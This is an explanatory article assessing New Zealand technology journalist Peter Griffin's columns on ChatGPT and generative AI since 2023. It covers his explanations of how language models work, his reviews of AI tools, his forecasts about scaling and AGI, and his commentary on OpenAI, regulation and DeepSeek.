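# Peter Griffin's writing on ChatGPT and generative AI since 2023

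## Who is Peter Griffin, and how does he explain generative AI?

Peter Griffin is a technology journalist in Wellington, New Zealand. Since 2011 he has written the technology column of the New Zealand Listener, a weekly magazine of current affairs and culture. Since early 2023 he has written repeatedly about ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. ChatGPT is the best-known example of generative AI, which is software that produces new text, images, sound, video or computer code in response to a request. Griffin writes for general readers and people who run businesses, and he tends to explain the technology in a sentence or two before making a point about price, jobs or policy. Most of these explanations are sound, but a few misdescribe how the software works, and one of those errors matters to anyone who relies on its answers.

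### Career and outlets

Griffin came to AI from technology reporting and science communication. He was technology editor of the New Zealand Herald, the Auckland daily, before he founded the Science Media Centre, a Wellington office that puts journalists in touch with scientists. According to an older biography, The Spinoff's *Peter Griffin*, he also founded Sciblogs, a science blogging site, and went to the United States as a Fulbright-Harkness fellow in 2012 to study centres of public interest journalism. He ran the Science Media Centre from 2008 to 2018, according to Kete Books' *Peter Griffin* page, and the centre's staff posted a farewell in July 2018 (*SMC staff farewell Peter Griffin*).

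Griffin's longest-running current job is his New Zealand Listener column, which he has written since 2011 with one break. The magazine's *Peter Griffin* page also lists features "on everything from AI to the presence of Big Tech in our lives". His features stopped in 2020 when the publisher Bauer Media shut its New Zealand operation, as the technology journalist Bill Bennett noted at the time, and did not resume until a new owner bought the magazine.

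He also writes opinion columns for the business news site BusinessDesk, where he ended 2022 with five technology predictions for the following year, and hosts its weekly podcast, *The Business of Tech*. 2degrees Business, the business arm of a New Zealand telecommunications company, sponsors the podcast. Many of the guests also have something to sell. Recent ones include the founders of Marloo, which makes an AI note-taker for financial advisers, and of Ideally, which uses AI for market research. This doesn't discredit the interviews, but listeners often hear the case for AI from people whose companies depend on it.

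Griffin is technology correspondent for RNZ, the public radio broadcaster. RNZ's *Peter Griffin* page lists segments from 2023 on a tool for detecting ChatGPT cheating, the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the sacking and return of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He still held the post in February 2026, when he discussed whether AI threatens companies that rent out software in RNZ's *Will AI kill SaaS, govt invests in fusion as MethaneSAT failings examined* (2026).

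Griffin's weekly round-up, "Griffin on Tech", ran on the Techblog of IT Professionals NZ (ITP), the membership body for the country's technology workers. A typical instalment, *An AI nothingburger and X chief groks out*, from July 2025, opens with a long item on the government's new AI strategy, followed by a short one on the departure of the chief executive of the social network X, and ends with notes from that week's podcast. His Science Media Centre background shows in his sourcing, as he takes his verdict on the strategy largely from academics, one of whom had commented to the Centre. Other instalments covered the release of GPT-5 and Air New Zealand's deal with OpenAI.

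ITP has since collapsed. Its board found in 2025 that old debts had made it insolvent, the Australian Computer Society reported in *New Zealand tech professionals body shuts down*. Members appointed a liquidator on 1 December 2025, according to the New Zealand Gazette's liquidation notice (2025), while ITP looked for another organisation to take in its community. The podcast has continued, and in late 2025 Griffin's BusinessDesk episode notes partly replaced the round-up, with a "weekly tech reading list" under the interview summary.

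### "A sense of dread"

Griffin's first long piece on the subject was *Out of the bag*, a Listener feature published in March 2023. He recalled spending a couple of days with ChatGPT the previous December and thinking he "might soon be out of a job", because he had made his living from writing for more than 20 years and the chatbot could produce university essays, finished articles, poems and song lyrics in seconds (Griffin, 2023).

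He supported the alarm by claiming that ChatGPT had 100 million registered users by the middle of January, a faster start than Netflix or TikTok. The figure is roughly right, but he was wrong to describe it as registrations. Analysts at the bank UBS had estimated from web traffic that about 100 million people used ChatGPT during January. OpenAI had not published a count of registrations.

Griffin also gives his first definition in the feature, writing that ChatGPT runs on a large language model named GPT-3.5, which "draws on the internet's bottomless pit of data" to produce convincing answers. "Draws on" is accurate if it means that OpenAI trained the model on data from the internet, but the model did not look things up online when someone typed in a question.

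### How a large language model works

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Its developers train it on text to predict what comes next. Before training, the parameters are close to random and the model's predictions are useless.

Training begins with a huge collection of text from web pages, books and other sources. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Suppose that, given "The capital of New Zealand is", the model assigns "Wellington", the next word in the text, a probability of 0.2. The training software calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. Here it is −ln(0.2), or about 1.61. The software works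 out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the penalty, then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. If the probability of "Wellington" later reaches 0.6, the penalty falls to about 0.51. Repeating this process over hundreds of billions of tokens moves the parameters towards values that capture grammar, style, many facts and some ability to reason.

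The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so OpenAI added a second training stage for ChatGPT. People wrote examples of good replies and ranked competing replies from the model. A second network learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI adjusted the language model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely.

The model answers questions using the same prediction step, with its parameters now fixed. It takes the user's question and computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually from among the most likely. The software adds that token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Without a search tool, the model doesn't open any web pages, and it has no stored pages to consult. It can reproduce some passages word for word if they occurred often enough in training, but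 it generates them from its parameters.

### Why ChatGPT was not a better Siri

Griffin's best short explanation is in an early 2023 column on the New Zealand Herald's website. It addresses why Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant could not talk like ChatGPT, even though Apple had launched Siri in 2011 and Amazon had sold Alexa speakers since 2014. Many people had this question at the time.

Griffin says that ChatGPT and the older voice assistants use different kinds of AI. The older assistants understand "a limited, if large, list of questions and requests", look for a matching answer in their sources, and apologise when they find none. ChatGPT composes its reply, using a model trained on text from the web. This is a fair account. The older assistants turned speech into text, sorted the request into one of a fixed set of types (weather, timer, music), picked out details such as the city, and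 passed them to a program written for that type. They had no program for questions outside the set. Griffin slightly overstates the difference, since the older assistants also used neural networks to recognise speech and sort requests, but they did not use them to compose open-ended answers.

He adds a commercial explanation, that the companies sold the speakers cheaply hoping people would use them to organise their lives and shop, but people asked about the weather and film times instead. Griffin used his own Google speakers to play music and control the lights. He expected the companies to build conversational AI into their assistants "hastily", and thought his own devices would need only a software upgrade. He was closer on the upgrade than on the timing. Amazon did not announce its generative version, Alexa+, until February 2025, and Google began moving existing home speakers to its Gemini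 models only that October.

In the same New Zealand Herald column, Griffin warns that ChatGPT "will make stuff up just to keep you happy" unless a "content censor" at OpenAI intervenes, and that users must check its answers thoroughly. The advice is right, but the explanation is only partly right. A model has no wish to please anyone, but people's rankings shaped its replies in the second stage of training, and people tend to prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance. Griffin is mistaken about the censor, because OpenAI's filters existed to block harmful or offensive material and would not catch a false date or an invented book title.

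### Where the errors come from

By the middle of the year, Griffin (2023) had a different and worse explanation. He wrote in *Is KiwiGPT the answer to keeping AI accessible to everyone?* that the free ChatGPT makes many factual errors because "it is simply pulling information from the web".

In June 2023, the free version of ChatGPT had no search tool and generated its answers from patterns in its parameters. An opinion piece in the business magazine Raconteur correctly states that the knowledge in ChatGPT's output comes from its training data. London Business School's *We need to talk about ChatGPT* likewise describes a network trained on a massive amount of text, but exaggerates in saying that this meant everything on the internet.

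The distinction matters because the two accounts predict different errors. If ChatGPT copied from web pages, a reader could trace each of its mistakes to a page that made the same mistake. Some of its mistakes do come from the many falsehoods in its training text. But the errors people noticed in 2023 were often court cases, quotations and academic references that did not exist. These are hallucinations, false statements that a model produces as if they were fact. They arise because the model always has some likely next token, even when the training text held too little about the subject to make that token true. The model has learned the form of an academic reference very well, and that form is the same whether the paper is real or imaginary.

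Further down the same column, Griffin correctly reports that even the paid version "still draws only on training data up to September 2021" unless the user tells it to search with Bing. This contradicts his opening, which would lead a reader to expect current answers. September 2021 was the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ended, and software that pulled its answers from the web would not have had one.

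His sentence has become less wrong because chatbots now routinely search the web. The software fetches pages and gives the model their text along with the question, and the model writes a reply from both. Errors can then come from a bad page, from the model misreading a good one, or, as before, from the model's parameters.

### Parameters and the "bigger brain"

In the June 2023 column, Griffin explains why OpenAI charged for its better model, GPT-4. He calls the paid service "ChatGPT Premium", but its name was ChatGPT Plus. He correctly defines parameters as "the weights and biases" that the model applies to produce its responses. Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the results, adds a bias and passes the total through a simple function. A unit with 1,000 inputs therefore has 1,001 parameters.

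The figures he attaches to this definition are less secure.

| What Griffin wrote in June 2023 | What OpenAI had published |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT uses 175 billion parameters | 175 billion for GPT-3, in 2020; no figure for GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 "is estimated to include trillions" | No figure; its technical report of March 2023 withheld the model's size |

The first number was a common mistake. It is the size of GPT-3, and journalists often applied it to GPT-3.5, although OpenAI never confirmed that the two models were the same size. Microsoft researchers listed ChatGPT at 20 billion parameters in an October 2023 paper, then withdrew the paper because they had taken the number from a press article and could not vouch for it. Griffin described the GPT-4 figure as "estimated", but "trillions" was higher than most estimates at the time, which ranged from one trillion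 to a little under two.

After the numbers, Griffin compares a neural network to a brain. He says it is "designed to replicate how the brain works", and that with GPT-4 "we are dealing with a bigger brain". The first claim is too strong. Neural networks loosely borrow the idea of many simple connected units from biology, but nobody designed GPT-4 to reproduce a brain, and the way it learns has no established counterpart in the brain.

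Griffin's word "bigger" is the more understandable error, because larger models trained on more text had generally done better, and the industry's strategy of scaling was based on this. But performance does not depend on size alone. In 2022 Google's sister company DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed both GPT-3 and DeepMind's own 280-billion-parameter Gopher because it had learned from far more text. OpenAI found in the same year that people preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with the second stage of training to those of the full GPT-3 without it. OpenAI did not disclose how much of GPT-4's improvement came from size, data or training method, so Griffin had no basis for attributing it to parameters. He also says OpenAI called GPT-4 "10 times more advanced", a claim that does not correspond to anything measurable. The company's technical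 report gave results test by test, such as a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of candidates and GPT-3.5 around the bottom tenth.

His claim about cost is better supported. In a model that uses all its parameters for every token, each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, or about 350 billion for a model the size of GPT-3, so more parameters mean more computing and a higher cost. This relationship is weaker in models that use only some of their parameters for each token. According to unconfirmed reports, GPT-4 is one of them.

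### Agents as Lego

Two years later, Griffin turned to explaining AI agents, systems that use software and websites to carry out a task in several steps. In the July 2025 round-up, he borrowed an image from a podcast guest, J.D. Trask, whose company Autohive sells a platform for building agents. Trask compared agents to an "infinite box of Lego" that needs the right person to put the pieces together.

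This is a useful warning to small business owners that someone will have to do the assembly, but it does not explain how an agent acts. The developer gives a language model a list of actions it may request, such as opening a file or sending an email. When the model's output contains a request, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. The model then predicts what comes next, as a chatbot does. A hallucination that would only put a false sentence on the screen in a chat can cause an agent to send an email, and every later step builds on the mistake.

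## What did he find the tools could and could not do?

Griffin tries AI tools on his own work: looking things up, finding old articles, following meetings and reading documents. He seldom gives the prompts he typed or the mistakes he found, so his reviews are better evidence of what one busy journalist thought worth paying for than of how accurate a tool was. His view of the price changed. In 2023 he was about to cancel a chatbot subscription that cost him $37 a month, and in 2025 he was paying $37 a month for another AI service and recommending it. (Prices are in New Zealand dollars unless marked US$.)

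### Two months on paid ChatGPT

By the end of June 2023, Griffin had been paying for ChatGPT Plus for two months. He found its conversation "more nuanced and coherent" than that of the free version, which he thought studious but not very intuitive. He also liked Plus's longer memory within a conversation. He still planned to cancel because of the price, which he thought limited the service to business use.

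Griffin's list of things he would miss included ChatGPT's ability to answer from images, such as suggesting recipes from a photo of a fridge's contents. Ordinary subscribers could not do this in June 2023. AIwire (2023) reported when GPT-4 launched that March that image input was still a research feature, unavailable even to paying ChatGPT users. Plus users got it on 25 September 2023, almost three months after the column, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Be My Eyes, an app for blind people and people with low vision, had early access, and OpenAI's account of that trial included a photo of a fridge's contents as an example. Griffin was probably repeating OpenAI's publicity, not describing something he had done.

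The other extra he mentioned, searching the web with Bing, did exist when the column appeared. OpenAI had begun offering it to Plus users on 12 May, but switched it off on 3 July, three days after the column, because it could reproduce the full text of a web page on request. OpenAI restored it on 27 September.

### Five tools for work

That October, Griffin (2023), in *Give yourself an AI work upgrade*, recommended five tools that he was using himself.

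| Tool | Price | What worked | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, for research | Free, or US$20 a month for Plus | General summaries, with better answers from Plus | Many factual errors; nothing after September 2021 |
| Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot | Free | Current answers, with references | Facts still needed checking; its images were hit and miss |
| Beautiful.ai, for slides | Limited free version, or from US$12 a month | Quick designs from templates and typed requests | Nothing named |
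| Midjourney, for images | From US$10 a month | Atmospheric, abstract and generic pictures | Real objects and landmarks; an odd interface |
| Fireflies.ai, for meetings | Free, or US$10 per user a month | Transcripts, summaries and lists of action points | Nothing named |

Griffin repeats his earlier advice to check a chatbot's facts, which Bing Chat made easier by linking to its sources. He adds that Microsoft limited each session to 30 chats partly to prevent hallucinations. Such a limit may prevent errors late in a long conversation, but a model can invent something in its first reply.

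To illustrate ChatGPT's training cutoff, he says that anyone asking it to summarise the parties' climate policies before the 2023 election would be "out of luck". This was true of the free version, but he doesn't mention that Plus subscribers had been able to search the web again since late September.

Midjourney has trouble with landmarks because image generators learn which shapes, colours and textures tend to go with which words. That is enough to draw a typical mountain lake, but a picture of a particular building has to match that building. Griffin also objects on principle that developers trained these systems on millions of images from the web, usually without crediting the artists and photographers. He still recommends Midjourney as an alternative to "overpriced and cliched" stock photographs. He does not mention that stock libraries pay photographers when their pictures sell, so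 a business that follows his advice moves money away from the people whose work he says the industry took.

He was most enthusiastic about Fireflies.ai, which he suggested for catching up on a missed meeting. That is also its riskiest use, since someone who wasn't there cannot tell if an action point is wrong or missing. General chatbots can now also do this work and make slides. OpenAI added meeting notes to ChatGPT in September 2026 and a slide editor in October, both for some paid plans. It also added transcription of uploaded recordings, with a warning that transcripts may contain errors.

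### Searching his own articles, then the web

In a February 2024 feature for the NZ Herald, Griffin wrote that Duet AI, an assistant inside Google's email and office software, had "radically changed" how he found information in the thousands of articles he kept in Google Drive. He didn't give an example or say what he paid, but he put the price of such assistants at $30 to $40 a month. The benefit is plausible, because a language model can connect a question with an article that puts the same idea differently, while simple keyword search looks for the words the user typed. Griffin was also unusually well placed to catch mistakes, because he had written the articles.

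His most methodical trial came that November. In *Could ChatGPT Search kill Google?* (2024), Griffin described a week of searching the web with ChatGPT Search, a new feature then open to Plus subscribers and people on a waiting list. He was a Plus member again, at US$20 a month. He gave ChatGPT and Google the same three tasks:

- **Wellington's weather for the next ten days.** Google returned links to forecasting sites, including MetService, the national forecaster. ChatGPT drew on similar sites and set out the forecast itself.
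- **The latest polls in the US presidential election.** Google listed news stories, while ChatGPT summarised them and called the race a "near tie".
- **The main attractions for a visitor to New Zealand.** Both had Milford Sound, Rotorua and Tongariro National Park in their top four. Google followed its AI summary with paid links to a tour company, which Griffin found cluttered but handy for prices and availability.

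He called ChatGPT "in many ways, a far better search experience" and found it better than Perplexity, the AI search tool he had been using. It was slower, sometimes still writing its answer 10 to 15 seconds after he asked, and weaker than Google on maps, shopping, travel and restaurants. He liked the lack of adverts but doubted that OpenAI would resist them for long.

The comparison is mostly about presentation. Griffin doesn't report checking the forecast against MetService or the summary against the polls. He notes that ChatGPT cited its sources and that many of them were the same as Google's, but readers can't tell from a list of citations what is missing. Four days before his column appeared, Mahadevan (2024), in *ChatGPT rolls out a Google competitor with a skewed view*, had reported for the journalism institute Poynter that the service left out New York Times articles and some newsrooms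 with paywalls, and seemed to favour publishers that had licensed their work to OpenAI. Such omissions might matter in a search about an election, though they hardly matter for the weather.

Google was still alive a year after Griffin posed the question in his headline. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie wrote in *The Future of Search* (2025) that typing a few words into Google would probably still bring up the right link, below some adverts and an AI summary, but he considered the company's future far from certain.

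### NotebookLM, and why documents help

Griffin's warmest review is of Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions about material the user supplies. In *This virtual research assistant is actually useful* (2025), he describes giving it half a dozen documents about a property he was thinking of buying, as he was short of time. It condensed the legal and technical material into a briefing within a minute. A few minutes later, it produced a recording of two artificial podcast hosts discussing the details in plain language. When he then read the documents himself, he knew what to look for.

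He now started every large research task this way and thought it saved him hours a week. He also used NotebookLM to teach himself philosophy, with podcasts made from sources such as Wikipedia and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and he liked being able to interrupt the hosts with questions. He paid $37 a month for Google AI Pro, a bundle that included NotebookLM and two terabytes of storage, and called the price hefty but worth it.

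Griffin's explanation for the tool's reliability is that its answers are "grounded only in the user's uploaded sources" unless the user directs it to websites as well. Products differ in detail, but most tools of this kind work in roughly the following way:

1. The software extracts the text from the user's files and cuts it into passages, often a few hundred words long.
2. A second model converts each passage into a long list of numbers. Its training gives passages with similar meanings similar lists.
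3. When the user asks a question, the software converts that into a list as well and finds the passages whose lists are closest. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is near 1 for closely related texts and near 0 for unrelated ones. A question about whether the neighbours can cross the land may therefore find a clause about a "right of way", though the two have hardly a word in common.
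4. The software gives the language model the best passages, the question, and an instruction to answer from those passages and cite them.
5. The language model writes its reply in the same way as a general chatbot.

If the documents are short, the software can skip the selection and give the model everything.

Suppose the buyer asks how much the council charges in rates on the property. A general chatbot with no search tool has no access to the bill, so any amount it gives will be a plausible invention, like the academic references ChatGPT made up in 2023. If the bill is included in the model's input, the model is by far most likely to give the amount printed on it. The buyer can then use the citation to check that amount against the bill.

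Griffin says errors survive because the tool can't correct mistakes in the documents, but there are several other reasons. The software may select the wrong passages and miss, for example, an exception on page 40 that reverses the rule on page 3. The model may conflate two figures or leave out a condition when summarising. If the documents don't contain the answer, it may still make one up from its parameters. The instruction to use only the sources makes this less likely but can't rule it out, because it is just more text in the input, so "grounded only" is too strong a description.

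Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post also found that chatbots made up facts, even when they had a document to work from. In a column quoted in the forum thread *The AI Fight Club (Washington Post)*, he wrote that Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, was the only one that never did so in his document tests.

Grounding probably explains much of why Griffin changed his mind. Factual errors had been his main complaint about ChatGPT since 2023, and NotebookLM made them rarer and easier to catch. But he was also comparing a newer model with one two years older, and a bundle that included storage with a chatbot alone. The property summary also suited the tool, because he treated it as a first pass and then read the documents himself, which is the safest way to use it. The philosophy podcasts were riskier, because he was learning an unfamiliar subject by ear and was less likely to notice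 a mistake.

In mid-2025, Griffin described NotebookLM as the best of the tools then available. A year later, the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that a well-known guide to AI tools by Ethan Mollick, a business professor, had shifted from covering chatbots to covering agents that do hours of work in one go, and that Google's Gemini had dropped off Mollick's list (Willison, 2026).

### AI friends for lonely people

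In a May 2025 New Zealand Listener column, Griffin objected to Mark Zuckerberg's plans over what people should use AI for. Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants something like 15, and suggested that AI could meet some of the demand.

Griffin tried the new Meta AI app, which lets the user talk over it as in a conversation. He wrote on the NZ Herald website that it gave him the weather in Fahrenheit, misunderstood him and offered irrelevant information, until he went back to typing. He still expected convincing AI companions within a few years, so his argument didn't depend on these faults.

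He accepts that loneliness is a serious problem, citing a Stats NZ survey in which 656,000 New Zealanders were lonely at least some of the time. He argues that a chatbot may ease the feeling for a while but cannot offer real empathy, shared experience or physical presence. He also considers Meta the wrong company to try, because it earns its money from advertising and can target people with ads based on what they tell its chatbot. A memoir by the former Facebook executive Sarah Wynn-Williams also describes Zuckerberg's indifference to evidence of harm. Griffin calls the result a "loneliness economy", in which people isolated by technology are then sold a remedy.

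The commercial half of this argument is stronger than the psychological half, for which Griffin refers to "research" without naming any. He also makes Zuckerberg's position sound more extreme than it was. He quotes Zuckerberg on the advantages of physical connection but omits his statement, quoted by FlowingData (2025), that AI would "probably not" replace connections in person. Still, others interpreted the proposal much as Griffin did. Justin McLeod, then head of the dating app Hinge, called it "an extraordinarily reductive view of what a friendship is", according to Fortune (2025), though a dating company has a commercial interest in human relationships.

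More fluent software would fix the faults Griffin found in the app, and voice assistants have kept improving. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released a voice model with more natural accents. These improvements would not resolve his main objection, which concerns what a companion is and who profits from it.

### What has become of the other limits

**Factual errors** have become easier to avoid, but they remain. An August 2025 article on NZCity used a botched map of North America to argue that GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, could not tell whether its output was accurate. OpenAI has replaced that model several times since, but in March 2026 the Reynolds Center for Business Journalism's *New AI tools that are genuinely useful to business journalists* reported that worries about accuracy and hallucinations persisted alongside powerful new features. Griffin's advice to check the facts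 still holds.

**The training cutoff** is largely no longer a practical obstacle. By January 2025 OpenAI had given all ChatGPT users web search, according to the North Carolina Bar Association's *ChatGPT Search Has Arrived for Everyone* (2025). The task that Griffin said would fail in 2023 had become ordinary by the next election. In *Is AI influencing how we vote?*, Wheeler (2026) wrote that New Zealanders were asking AI about the parties and that it was scanning the internet for answers. Wheeler, who advises on AI search at the public relations firm Pead, worried instead that AI now acts as an editor, selecting which parts of the internet voters see. Mahadevan had raised much the same concern about ChatGPT Search.

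**Weak pictures of real places** have probably improved, though the evidence is indirect. In Fowler's tests, Gemini removed a person from a photograph so cleanly that a photojournalist could not tell AI had done it. That shows how convincing the pictures have become, but they can still be wrong about a particular place, as GPT-5's map showed.

**Uncredited use of artists' work** is still disputed. In June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, alleging that it had copied their characters. Crediting artists afterwards is also hard, because training blends the influence of millions of pictures into one set of parameters and a generator keeps no record of which ones shaped a new image.

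## How has he judged claims about AI's progress?

Griffin's product reviews cover what a tool could do when he tried it, but in his industry columns he has to judge where the technology is heading and whether to believe the people selling it. He has distrusted the AI companies' motives since 2023, and their conduct has given him little reason to stop. His forecasts of the software's abilities were cautious, and progress in 2025 and 2026 went well beyond them.

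### Altman asks for rules

In May 2023 Sam Altman urged the US Congress to regulate AI. In *The need to regulate AI is becoming urgent*, Griffin (2023) called the plea self-serving. He argued that generative AI could no longer be contained and that, because OpenAI led the market, rules would give it an advantage over the competitors behind it. He noted that Altman had turned a non-profit meant to counter Google into a for-profit business backed by US$10 billion from Microsoft, and quoted Elon Musk, who likened this to a rainforest charity becoming a lumber company. Griffin doesn't mention that Musk had registered a rival AI company in March 2023.

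He then wrote that "we should still regulate AI". The two halves of this argument are compatible, because a proposal can benefit the person who makes it and still be good. But lawyers, testing and paperwork cost a rich company proportionately less than a start-up, so the regulation Griffin wants could strengthen the company he distrusts. He needs rules that avoid this, and he describes a possible model in the same column but doesn't connect it to this problem.

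The model is the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, which would set duties according to how people use a system. Makers of spam filters would face only a code of conduct, while makers of chatbots would have to be open about how their chatbots work. AI used for employment, immigration or justice would need a formal assessment, and social scoring would be banned. Griffin puts the maximum fine at $50 million, but leaves out that the draft allowed a fine of 6% of worldwide turnover if that was higher. For Microsoft, that would have exceeded US$10 billion.

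Altman had instead asked for a new agency to license the most capable models, and he told senators that it should spare smaller companies. That weakens Griffin's charge a little, but a threshold just below OpenAI's best model would still have forced any serious rival to apply for a license.

OpenAI's later conduct fits the word "self-serving" better than it fits Griffin's explanation. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied the EU to keep its general-purpose models out of the high-risk category. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". OpenAI was still the market leader, so if licensing mainly protected leaders, he had good reason to keep asking for it.

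Griffin repeatedly wrote about OpenAI's motives. Early in 2024 he wrote in the NZ Herald that its non-profit remit looked "shaky", and noted that it had quietly softened its ban on military uses. In a round-up later that year, he covered the news that Sam Altman might become a major shareholder. The ITP Techblog summary of the round-up calls it "rather telling" that senior executives were leaving instead of waiting to cash in. He was right about the remit, since OpenAI restructured its business as a for-profit public benefit corporation in October 2025. Altman received no shares in the restructuring.

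### What he expected in 2023 and 2024

On the first anniversary of ChatGPT's launch, Griffin admitted in his BusinessDesk column *The year AI overshadowed all things tech* that he had not seen the boom coming. He recalled being "impressed and bemused" by the chatbot in December 2022, but when he asked himself whether he had thought it would spawn something this big, his answer was "Hell, no!" In March 2023, he had recalled fearing for his job during those same few days. Both memories may be accurate, because someone can see that a program writes well without foreseeing an investment boom. OpenAI hadn't foreseen it either, and had released ChatGPT as a low-key "research preview".

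His most detailed forecasts came ten weeks later in *What's the wAlt?*, the Listener feature that also described his use of Duet AI (Griffin, 2024). Some of the predictions are his own and others come from people he quotes.

| Forecast, February 2024 | Whose view | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses will adopt office "copilots" during 2024 | Griffin | Slower than he expected: by January 2026 Microsoft had sold 15 million Copilot seats to a base of about 450 million office subscriptions |
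| Chatbots will probably handle text, images, audio and video together | Griffin | Largely correct, and already under way |
| Agents could do mundane office administration | Griffin | Correct, but later; OpenAI released its first web-browsing agent in January 2025 |
| GPT-4 has reached a temporary "algorithmic ceiling" | Unnamed experts | OpenAI's o1 broke through in September 2024 |
| Human-level thinking is "a world away" | Griffin | He gave no date |
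| Another AI winter may be near | Rodney Brooks | None by late 2026 |

Griffin's forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, is the hardest to judge. In the same passage he mentioned reports that OpenAI had a model named Q* that could answer primary-school mathematics questions, and said experts saw this as a major step towards AGI. GPT-4 had already scored 92% on a standard set of such problems in March 2023. Q* mattered because of its method, which OpenAI developed into o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering.

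Mathematics then advanced far faster than Griffin's phrase "a world away" suggested. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Sloan (2026), in *The human voice*, admired the note announcing the proof as "clearly and beautifully human". The proof does not settle whether Griffin was wrong, because AGI requires breadth as well as brilliance at one subject, but it does show that his phrase gave readers little idea of what the next three years would bring.

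Brooks, a roboticist whose company makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thought the gap between the hype and the reality might bring on another AI winter. This is a period in which funding and interest fall after AI disappoints its backers, as happened in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. Griffin reported this view without endorsing it, and he assumed continued growth in his own forecasts in the feature. The feature put OpenAI's possible value at US$80 billion to US$90 billion. By mid-2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier was describing talk of trillion-dollar valuations as OpenAI and Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. He also noted a slump in the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, but that does not amount to a collapse in research.

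### Had scaling stopped working?

By the end of 2024, many people in the industry thought progress was slowing. Griffin discussed "a slowdown in advancing AI large language models" on the radio that December, according to the programme notes for RNZ's *Tech in 2024* (2024). Four weeks later, the New Zealand Listener's *Big tech's AI race hits a steep hill* (2025) argued at length that progress was slowing. The magazine ran it online without a byline, so the argument is the Listener's and not necessarily Griffin's.

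The argument concerns scaling, the practice of improving models by making them larger and training them with more data and computing power. Companies were willing to spend billions on this because the benefit was predictable. In 2022 DeepMind fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the model's average penalty for each token it predicts, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. No model can remove the 1.69, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

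For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a penalty of about 1.94. Making both numbers ten times larger takes roughly 100 times the computing and lowers the penalty to about 1.81. Doing the same again takes roughly 100 times more computing still and lowers it only to about 1.75, half the previous improvement.

Griffin wrote that scaling laws might be reaching a plateau because bigger models no longer brought "proportional gains". But the laws never predicted proportional gains. The relevant questions were whether models were performing worse than the laws predicted, and whether small reductions in prediction error still led to useful new abilities.

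Griffin relied mainly on Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who had said that "the low-hanging fruit is gone" and that the hill was getting steeper. Pichai was more hopeful than this suggests. Shteriova (2024) reported in *Google CEO* that he also said he didn't "fully subscribe to the wall notion", and Landymore noted in *Google CEO Says Easy AI Gains Are Over* that he had not written off scaling. Griffin also wrote that Altman immediately disputed Pichai's claim, although Altman had posted "there is no wall" about three weeks before Pichai spoke.

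Griffin's more serious omission was "inference scaling", which means spending more computing on each answer. On 19 December, Willison (2024) described the new conventional wisdom that making models larger had stopped working and that inference scaling would take over. Griffin reported only the first claim. A few days later Willison quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who accepted that larger models were gaining less on hard tests but thought overall progress had, if anything, sped up. Clark's example was o3, which OpenAI had announced that week as the successor to o1.

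Models such as o3 go through an extra stage of training:

1. The developer gives the model problems whose answers software can check, such as sums or programming exercises.
2. The model writes out several attempts at each one, with its working.
3. The software marks the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely.

Over many rounds, the model learns to break a problem into steps. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher whom Willison quoted at the end of 2025, called this the year's major new stage of training. This training also undermines Griffin's claim that artificial data is "nowhere near as good as the real thing", because the model's attempts are artificial data and are useful because the software can discard the bad ones.

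Griffin had a point about the limits of relying on size alone. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which Altman introduced as a "giant, expensive model" that "won't crush benchmarks", according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Griffin also expected companies to make models more efficient, including through distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. Less than a week after his column, a Chinese company published a strong example of this.

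Griffin welcomed a slowdown in AI's progress because it would give governments time to regulate, workers time to retrain, and companies time to fix security problems before releasing stronger models. These reasons hold even if the forecast of a slowdown is wrong, and anyone who accepts them has more cause to worry if AI speeds up.

### DeepSeek and the US$6 million model

Griffin wrote his most enthusiastic column about the industry in response to R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. In *China’s DeepSeek shows the artificiality of the West’s supposed AI supremacy*, Griffin (2025) wrote that R1 outperformed the best American models and was up to 50 times more efficient in computer processing, and that DeepSeek claimed to have built it for US$6 million.

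The cost claim comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which the company built R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of US$2 an hour, which gives US$5.576 million. DeepSeek said this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying the 2,048 chips. In September 2025 DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1 had cost a further US$294,000 in computing.

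Griffin therefore had roughly the right number for the final training runs, but he compared it with what American companies had spent on "building and training" their models. A fairer comparison is with the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put at "a few tens of millions" of dollars in January 2025. On that comparison the saving was several-fold, not a hundredfold, though DeepSeek's result was still impressive.

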